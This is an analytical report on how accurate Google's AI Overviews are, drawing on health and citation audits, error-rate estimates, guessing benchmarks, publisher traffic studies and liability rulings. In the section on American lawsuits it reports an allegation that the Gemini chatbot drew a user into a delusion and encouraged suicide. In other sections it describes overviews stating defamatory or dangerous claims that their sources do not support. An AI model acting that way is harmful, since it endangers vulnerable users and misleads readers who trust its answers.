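Doctors wrote a marking scheme for each question in HealthBench. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to apply the schemes. In a separate check, its marks had matched doctors' marks slightly more closely than the doctors' marks matched one another.

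The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, and most of the loss came from leaving things out. They earned 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points, and even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content. The scoring schemes favour longer answers because they were designed for chatbot replies, which are slightly longer than the average summary of 283 words. Omissions can still matter a great deal in medicine. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Hu and others in which the vast majority of AI Overviews about baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards.

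The summaries did better on emergencies. When a question called for urgent care, 94.9% of them told the user to seek it with appropriate urgency. But for 2,065 of the questions, doctors had listed specific false or dangerous claims to watch for, and 22.2% of the summaries made at least one of them. One such claim was that a drug that can become toxic within days needs blood tests every two weeks. The 22.2% rate is the most worrying result in the audit, because longer answers would not correct these claims.

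To check the sources, the researchers used HallOumi, an older, public relative of Oumi's judging model. It compared each paragraph or bullet point with the pages linked to it and found support for 47.1%. Two people then checked 100 of the same statements by hand. HallOumi had recognised 76.1% of the statements they considered supported and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported, so it was too strict overall. A standard formula corrects for both kinds of mistake:

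corrected share = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 ≈ 56.7%

This correction depends on only 100 statements, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%. In one unsupported statement, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the linked pages gave that advice.

Agnoli and colleagues expected better-supported summaries to give better answers, but found practically no relationship between the two (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Summaries without links scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% for those with links.

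The researchers suggest that the pages may be out of date, that Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or that Google may find links after the model has written its answer. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without retrieval would help. Mistakes by the two judging models could also have hidden a weak relationship. The correlation was slightly higher among shorter questions, at 0.06.

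The audit and Xu and colleagues' study agree more closely on the quality of sources than their headline findings suggest. In the audit, AI Overviews cited commercial sites such as WebMD and Healthline more often than ordinary results did, and the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less often. The overviews' sources scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more credible sites than the whole first page of results, but slightly less credible ones than the top three results. People who read only the top few results would therefore see slightly less credible sources if they relied on the overview's instead.

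### Why the support figures differ

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2025 and February 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Short factual questions | Trending searches | Health questions, often long |
| Text that the judge read | The passages that the links point to | The full text of all readable cited pages | The full text of the pages linked to that statement |
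| Facts without a link of their own | No separate count | Compared with every cited page | Counted separately |
| Judging model | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, with a correction |
| Share supported | 67% of claims (February) | 89% of claims | About 57% of linked statements |

The subject of the questions doesn't explain the low figure for health. In the Washington University audit, health was the best category, with 94.8% of claims supported, though it included only 74 summaries. Question length may explain a little, since half of the Northwestern questions had more than 31 words, while most trending searches have only a few. But when Agnoli and colleagues kept only single questions of up to 44 words, HallOumi's figure rose only from 47.1% to 49.9%.

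The choice of text to check probably matters more. Many links in AI Overviews point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi gave its judging model only that passage, with the page's title and address. Suppose a linked passage says when a museum opened, and the next paragraph on the same page names its architect. A summary that mentions both facts would pass the Washington University check but fail Oumi's. Oumi acknowledges that Google may use text beyond the passages it links to. Its test is too strict as a measure of where Google's claims come from, but reasonable as a measure of what a hurried reader will find.

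Xu and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern considered only the pages linked to that statement. The Northwestern rule is closer to what readers do, because someone who doubts a sentence will click the link beside it and is unlikely to read all eight sources.

How an audit treats claims without links also makes a large difference to its result. In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no link, and the 56.7% figure excludes them. Counting them as unsupported would lower that figure to about 40%. In the Washington University audit, a claim without a link could still pass if any of the summary's sources supported it.

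Finally, the judging models make different mistakes. Correcting for HallOumi's mistakes raised the health figure by almost ten points. Oumi's 67% came from the newer HallOumi++, so the same correction can't be applied to it, although Agnoli and colleagues describe the two judges as the same model. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on a small sample of 25 accurate summaries and found that it wrongly rejected about 3% of what it judged.

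The gap almost disappears if one counts whole summaries instead of single claims. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in 41.9% of summaries, and Oumi found it in 44% of the correct ones. Despite their different methods, both audits suggest that most individual facts have support, but that more than half of AI Overviews include at least one that doesn't. (LaMDA's groundedness of 73.2% is not comparable with any of these figures, because its crowdworkers could look for support themselves.)

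### "Tens of millions" of errors an hour

The *New York Times* reported that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation needs three numbers:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share of searches with an overview × share of overviews that are wrong

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an AI Overview and 9% of the Overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and arrived at 57 million.

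In the Washington University audit, 13.7% of searches had an AI Overview. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million overviews an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 7 million of them inaccurate. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. That is 9% of 2.5 trillion, so Chandler appears to assume that half of all searches show an overview.

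Seven million is a better estimate than 51 million, but it isn't reliable either. The 9% comes from questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult, some of which have faulty answers, and it covers only the main fact in each summary. The 13.7% comes from trending searches in the United States, just over half of them about sport. These leave out most of what people look up on an ordinary day, such as a local plumber or a rare illness. Health questions in full sentences triggered an overview 96.4% of the time, while someone who types "facebook" to reach Facebook probably gets none.

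Very different assumptions can also give similar totals. If half of all searches showed an overview and only 2% of those were wrong, Google would still give almost 6 million wrong answers an hour. Google knows how often overviews appear and could publish the number, but it would need to test a random sample of real searches to find the error rate.

The totals are large mainly because Google handles so many searches, so they are little help in judging whether a particular answer is safe to believe. How many errors do harm depends on whether readers check the answers. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, writes that she usually trusts whatever the AI tells her, even though she covers AI as a reporter.

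### What the models know, with and without search

The *New York Times* reported that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests, and that Google said AI Overviews were more accurate because they search first. Oumi's 9% error rate for AI Overviews supports this, although the two tests may have used different questions and different versions of Gemini 3. The Decoder thought Search was probably running a less capable "Flash" version at the time. A less capable model might also explain why AI Overviews fell short of the near-perfect scores that Haas and colleagues report for models with search tools on SimpleQA Verified.

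Google's FACTS benchmarks separately test several skills that an AI Overview combines. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,104 questions about facts on Wikipedia, and kept only those that five open models all got wrong. The search test has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer, such as "What was the earliest film by the creator of *The Sopranos*?" Every model used the same search engine, Brave, so the results don't measure Google Search. In the grounding test, a model receives a document and must answer from it alone. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed each test.

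| Model | Memory | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its predecessor at recalling and finding facts but worse at limiting its answers to what a given document says. This drop in grounding is larger than the margins of error, which are about two points on each score. Oumi found the same pattern in Search when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, so Oumi's result is unlikely to be just an artifact of HallOumi++ or of checking short passages.

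One possible explanation is that a model with more stored knowledge adds more from memory. It might correctly name a museum's architect when the page it is summarising gives only the opening year. The answer is then more informative, but the reader can't check all of it against that page. Oumi suggests instead that models which reason at length before answering may hallucinate more. If the first explanation is right, Google could fix much of the problem by finding a source for each added fact or leaving it out.

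### How often the models guess

Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions in the memory test correctly and declined only 1.4%. It got the remaining questions, about 22%, wrong, and could have avoided those errors by declining to answer.

On SimpleQA Verified, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also answered almost every question (98.9%), getting about 55% right and 44% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined almost two thirds of the questions and got 19% of the total right and 16% wrong.

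The benchmark's main score strongly favours Gemini, 55.6 to 28.3. The score, known as F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted answers)

An extra guess raises the F1 score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. F1 discourages wild guesses, but it still rewards many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right, the incentive Kalai and colleagues criticised.

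Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, designed a benchmark to remove that incentive. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, so guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

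hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. Another answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72, so its rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. Both gave 8 wrong answers, but the first was far more useful because it answered 70 more questions correctly.

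In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, which Artificial Analysis gave as 28% in one place and 26% in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, lists Gemini 4 Argon as the lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The firm had removed questions that had become too easy, but this should barely affect the comparison, because correct answers don't count towards the rate. Google's newest models had clearly become much more willing to abstain.

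The rate alone doesn't show which model is more reliable, although Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026) presented its rise from 4% to 11% as a weakness of Carbon. Carbon's overall score of 54 was the highest of any model on the test. Together, that score and the 11% rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got more right, 68%, but its overall score of 46 implies that it also got 22% wrong.

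These results don't apply directly to Google Search. Argon and Carbon answered from memory, while AI Overviews start from web pages. A model that rarely guesses can still misread a page, as Google did with Yo-Yo Ma. Most people also don't use these models in Search, where AI Mode defaults to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon, the newer option for subscribers, brought small improvements in knowledge work, visual reasoning and coding. Those improvements don't show whether it guesses less.

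All three audits of AI Overviews ended before Google released any Gemini 4 model. If the new models' caution carries over to Search, a repeat of Oumi's test should find fewer wrong answers and more searches with no summary.

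## Revenue, publishers and liability as pressures on accuracy

Google could make its generated answers more reliable by running larger models, checking every sentence against its source before displaying it, or showing fewer summaries. Larger models and extra checks cost money and slow down the page. Showing fewer summaries is cheap, but it gives people less reason to use the feature. The error rates auditors found therefore result partly from business decisions.

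### The cost of an answer

Two weeks after Google announced Bard, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Inquirer Business' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023) reported his remark along with two estimates of the added expense. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that an ordinary search cost about a fifth of a cent, and that Google could face $6 billion in extra expenses by 2024 if a model like ChatGPT answered half of its queries in 50 words. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gave a lower estimate of $3 billion, partly because Google designs its own chips.

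These figures aren't very consistent. Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022, so spreading $6 billion over half of them would add about 0.36 cents to each. That would make a search with an answer nearly three times as expensive as one without. Under Hennessy's estimate of ten times, the extra cost would be almost $30 billion, half of Alphabet's profit that year. He may have been thinking of longer conversations. But even the lower estimates were large enough to affect which model Google chose.

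To save computing power, Google ran Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA, even though it was weaker on groundedness. Paul Daugherty, then Accenture's chief technology officer, said accuracy and the expense of scaling up were the two main reasons the largest companies had not released chatbots sooner. These reasons are connected, because a company can improve accuracy somewhat by paying for a bigger model.

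Answers have since become much cheaper to produce. Alphabet said in its *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024) that it had cut the cost of queries with AI Overviews by more than 90% in 18 months while doubling the size of the Gemini model behind them. Its *2026 Q1 Earnings Transcript* (2026) reports a cut of more than 30% in the cost of "core AI responses" since the move to Gemini 3. Prices have also fallen across the industry, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

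Alphabet publishes percentage reductions rather than actual costs, so the current cost per answer can only be estimated. If an answer initially cost about 0.36 cents, a 90% cut would bring that down to 0.036 cents. Answering half of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches would then cost about $900 million, or 0.4% of Search & other revenue in 2025. On these assumptions, Google could have a second model check every summary at little expense relative to that revenue. AI Mode probably costs more per answer because it runs several searches and writes longer responses.

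Finding time for checks is harder than paying for them. People expect search results at once, and a check like LaMDA's research loop would delay the page while the system ran more queries. Alphabet reports that it has cut the delay in Search by more than 35% over five years, even as it added AI features, but it does not say whether it gave up any checking to do so. Lower costs also let Google show more summaries, so it could reduce the share of wrong answers and still give more wrong answers in total.

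### Withholding doubtful answers

Suppose Google's system could estimate how likely each summary was to be right before showing it. Of 1,000 summaries, 600 have a 98% chance of being right, 300 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 60% chance.

| Summaries shown | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 918 | 82 |
| The 900 with at least a 90% chance | 858 | 42 |
| The 600 with a 98% chance | 588 | 12 |

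Hiding the most doubtful tenth of the summaries would remove almost half of the errors, but also 60 correct answers. Hiding the next 300 would remove 30 more errors and 270 correct answers, so each further gain in accuracy means losing more correct answers.

Google has a commercial reason to stay near the top of that table. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) credits AI Overviews and AI Mode with increasing total searches. According to Xinhua, Pichai told investors in October that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and he also attributed this to AI.

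Google withholds many summaries. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 7.5% of trending searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 26.6% for health and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Summaries were not clearly better supported by their sources in subjects where they appeared less often (the correlation between frequency and support was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only 19 subjects). Google may be avoiding sensitive subjects more than doubtful answers, although a single confidence threshold for every subject could produce the same result.

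### Clicks and advertising

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested what people do when the summaries are removed. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. They randomly assigned 396 of them to ordinary Google Search and 374 to a version in which the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The table covers only searches for which Google produced an overview.

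| | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, without ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The overviews reduced clicks to websites by 38%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal (2026) put the reduction at 39.8% in a later version of the analysis.

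The 38% loss applies only to the roughly 42% of searches that produced an overview. Across 100 searches of all kinds, the group without overviews would have made about 63 visits to websites and the group with them about 54, so the overall loss was nearer 15%. Many searches also end without a click for other reasons, as more than half of those in the table did even with the overview hidden.

Almost all of the drop in clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search when the overview was at the top, while overviews lower down made almost no difference. Google may put overviews at the top for different kinds of questions than it does lower down, so moving them down the page might not restore all the lost clicks.

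*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source on only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. If so few people open the links, Google loses little business when a cited page doesn't support the sentence it's cited for.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the commercial case for answering so often. People without overviews searched as often as people with them and reported finding information just as easily. Google could probably withhold more of its doubtful summaries without annoying many users. But two weeks is too short to show whether people would eventually switch to ChatGPT, and the fear that they would may influence Google more than any survey. A third group, sent to AI Mode for every search, dropped out much faster, and some installed other extensions to avoid it.

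The experiment found no measurable change in ad clicks, but there were only about 2 per 100 searches, so it could have missed a moderate effect. If the finding holds, Google loses little when a summary replaces a visit to a website, while the website's owner may lose money. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cite. Google's own ads still appeared on the results page, sometimes above the overview.

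Google also earns money by placing ads on other companies' sites. Rijo reported that Google showed 14% fewer of these ads in the third quarter of 2026. Fewer visits to those sites could explain the drop, but so could publishers moving to other advertising firms.

In 2023, The Conversation warned that chatbots could hurt Google's search business, because advertisers don't bid for a bot's answer. Google's "Search & other" revenue has kept growing since, but investors still worry. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) connected October's fall in the share price to the difficulty of making money from AI search, although Xinhua attributed the drop in quarterly profit largely to losses on investments.

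Google has already put ads into AI Overviews and is now concentrating on AI Mode, and ads in the Gemini chatbot will follow, according to The Decoder. A company that sells ads for laptops has a reason to favour some answers when someone asks which laptop to buy. None of the three accuracy audits examined this risk. An auditor could look for it by asking about the same products before and after their makers start to advertise.

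### What lost visits could do to the sources

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how AI Overviews affected traffic to Wikipedia, one of the sites the summaries cite most. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France at any point that year. The researchers compared visits from search engines before and after the American launch for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German.

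Average monthly visits to an English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the German version fell to 89.2% of their earlier level, which gives an idea of what would have happened without AI Overviews.

0.843 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.945, a loss of about 5.5%

The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan translate this into roughly 100 million lost visits a month. In an earlier version of their study, they estimated the loss at about 15%. Xu and colleagues cite that figure, but the October 2026 version replaces it.

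The 5% loss understates the effect on people who saw the summaries, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are American. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, they made 12% to 14% fewer visits. The method can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from anything else that reduced English traffic, but not German or French, after May 2024. Agarwal and Sen's random assignment avoids that problem.

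The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views fell 8% year over year and blamed social video as well as AI search, according to Storyboard18's *Wikipedia reports 8% fall in human traffic amid rise of AI search* (2025).

Some commercial publishers have lost far more. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews can't explain the whole decline in traffic, since Google launched them after two of those three years had passed. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Reddit, however, seems to have gained. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and others in which AI Overviews led to more comments in Reddit's communities.

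If publishers lose income, Google's answers could get worse over several years. A travel site with fewer visitors earns less from ads and might stop paying someone to update its pages. The old pages stay online, and Google's model repeats last year's ferry times. An audit that checks whether sources support the answers would miss the error, because the page still supports the answer. Other publishers might put their work behind a paywall or withhold it from Google. Pages whose owners make money in other ways, such as a company promoting its own product, would then make up a larger share of the text available to the model.

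Researchers have measured the loss of visits, but the later steps are mostly conjecture. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite weak evidence from Lyu and others that people edited some Wikipedia articles less after ChatGPT appeared. A better test would check whether the articles that lost the most readers to AI Overviews now contain more outdated facts.

Google disputes that its summaries harm publishers. It argues that they help people find useful pages and lead them to search more, and claims that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In July 2026 it told investors that its AI features were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". Google (2025) had referred to billions of clicks a day.

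Neither total shows how many clicks websites would have received without the summaries, which is the point in dispute. The claim about quality is easier to test, and Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the two groups in how long people who clicked stayed on a site or how often they left immediately.

### Linking to a claim and stating it

If a search engine links to a page that calls a company a fraud, the accusation belongs to the page's author. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, liable only if they fail to act after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. A newspaper that prints the accusation in its own words is directly liable.

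On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich treated AI Overviews like a newspaper. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for their name with the German word for a scam produced an overview that began with "Yes", described them as known for dubious business practices, and connected them with firms they had nothing to do with. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, didn't mention them.

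According to PPC Land, the court gave three grounds. First, the overview had its own wording and structure, including headings and advice found in none of the sources. Second, it made claims that none of the sources made, which the court considered the most important point. Third, if Google were not responsible for those claims, nobody would be, because the publishers could hardly sue websites that had never made them.

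Germany's highest civil court had ruled that search engines need not check pages in advance, because people could not use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges thought an AI Overview was convenient but not essential, since the links already make the web manageable. They added that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Xu and colleagues' audit, which used a commercial language model to make this comparison, suggests that it is practical.

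Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that the overview read as a complete statement and carried no warning, so readers had no reason to doubt it. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link. The finding that people open a cited source on about 1% of visits supports the court's view.

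The publishers won only part of their case. The court refused to ban a claim about their work with a debt collector because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The court also did not decide whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained. Their lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February, and Google directed them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced much the same text.

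The injunction is preliminary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation. Google said it would appeal, according to Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026). In a statement quoted by Security Management, it said the "overwhelming majority" of its responses were accurate. The Decoder (2026) noted that Google also repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", an argument the court had just rejected. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the liability question in a separate case from Hamm. A Frankfurt court had earlier accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

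Liability of this kind gives Google a reason to check that its summaries match their sources, the area where the audits found them weakest. But it protects only people and companies with a reputation to defend. A museum, for example, is unlikely to sue over the wrong opening year. Google could also avoid liability by showing no summary when someone searches for a company's name and the word "scam", which would prevent false accusations but also remove accurate warnings about fraud.

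### American lawsuits

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. This covers ordinary search results, but it's much less clear that it covers text written by a company's own model. *LTL LED v. Google*, a defamation case that began in Minnesota in 2025, raises this question. The solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that it lost customers because an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Under American law, a company like Wolf River generally has to prove that the statement was false and that Google was at least careless.

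A wrongful-death suit filed in federal court in California in March 2026 concerns the Gemini chatbot rather than Search. A father alleges that Gemini drew his adult son into a delusion and encouraged him to take his own life. Google responded that the chatbot had told the man it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. If the allegations are true, better retrieval would have helped little, because the failure developed over long personal conversations. When Google launched Bard, it limited the length of conversations, which made the chatbot less engaging but reduced this kind of risk.

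### Regulators

Competition authorities are also putting pressure on Google, though mostly over market power and its treatment of publishers. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta decided the remedies in the American case over Google's search monopoly. He let Google keep its Chrome browser, but barred exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026. If the remedies survive, a phone maker could offer a rival assistant beside Gemini, and that rival could have better data for retrieval. This competition would reward accuracy only if users could tell which assistant was more accurate.

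The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Independent Publishers Alliance had complained to the Commission about lost traffic in June 2025. PPC Land reported that by July 2026 the Commission was separately preparing a record fine under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The Commission's concerns included whether Google favours its own overviews over other companies' pages.

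Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed in January 2026 that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews. During Xu and colleagues' study that spring, the available controls also affected how a site appeared in ordinary search results, so publishers that opted out were at a disadvantage there. Google has since begun to offer a separate control.

Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out will help publishers much, because Google can write the summary from other pages and the visitor still won't click. Opting out could also make the answers less accurate, for example if a careful medical publisher withdraws and a supplement seller stays. Paying publishers for each citation would keep more of them in, but it would pay them whether or not the cited page was right. Agarwal and Sen also suggest making the source links much more prominent. That seems better for accuracy,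 since more readers would see when a page doesn't support the answer.

### Does putting answers into Search make things better or worse?

The argument that integration improves accuracy rests on three premises:

1. Retrieval gives the model current evidence, so it has less need to guess.
2. Google's ranking systems choose reliable pages.
3. Google has a reputation to protect, so it corrects errors.

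The argument that integration increases harm has three of its own:

1. Search shows answers by default to people who didn't ask for them.
2. Few of those people check.
3. Google has commercial reasons to answer when it should stay silent.

There is good evidence that retrieval makes answers more accurate. Gemini 3 was wrong far more often in Google's own tests than AI Overviews were in Oumi's, though the two tests may not have used the same questions. Retrieval has done less to ensure that the cited sources support the answers, which they did less often in Oumi's second test even though accuracy improved.

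Good ranking gives the model better pages to read, but the model can still misreport them. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, where the *New York Times* scores 0.86 and Facebook 0.41, Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cite averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the first page of results. But they had scores for only 60% of the citations, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most cited sites. They also found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claims.

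Concern for reputation pushes a company to fix mainly the errors that become widely known. Google changed its system within weeks of the advice to put glue on pizza. The Munich publishers had a more serious problem, and they received a request for further information three weeks after they complained.

Users do, however, see AI Overviews by default, because they can't turn them off. The evidence that people don't check the summaries is also fairly strong, though a low click rate exaggerates the problem. Some readers compare the summary with the headlines below it without opening anything, as the man who searched for Hulk Hogan did, and many questions aren't worth checking.

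The evidence of pressure to answer is mixed. Google often shows no summary for political searches, and its newest models guess much less than their predecessors. But Google showed a summary for almost every health question in the Northwestern audit, and some of those summaries made false or dangerous claims. A company that put caution first would have shown only ordinary search results for more of those questions.

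The two conclusions are compatible because one is about the accuracy of each answer and the other is about total harm. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and gets 20% wrong, while a search engine using the same model answers 500 million and gets 5% wrong. The search engine's error rate is a quarter of the chatbot's, but it gives 25 million wrong answers a day, compared with the chatbot's 2 million.

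Even this comparison leaves out what people would have believed without the summary. Someone who reads three links can also get the wrong year for a museum or the wrong dose of a medicine. If ordinary results mislead people more often than the summaries do, showing summaries by default reduces harm. Agarwal and Sen asked participants how easy it was to find information, but not whether the information was correct. Their extension could help researchers test accuracy by giving people with and without overviews the same questions to look up and marking their answers.
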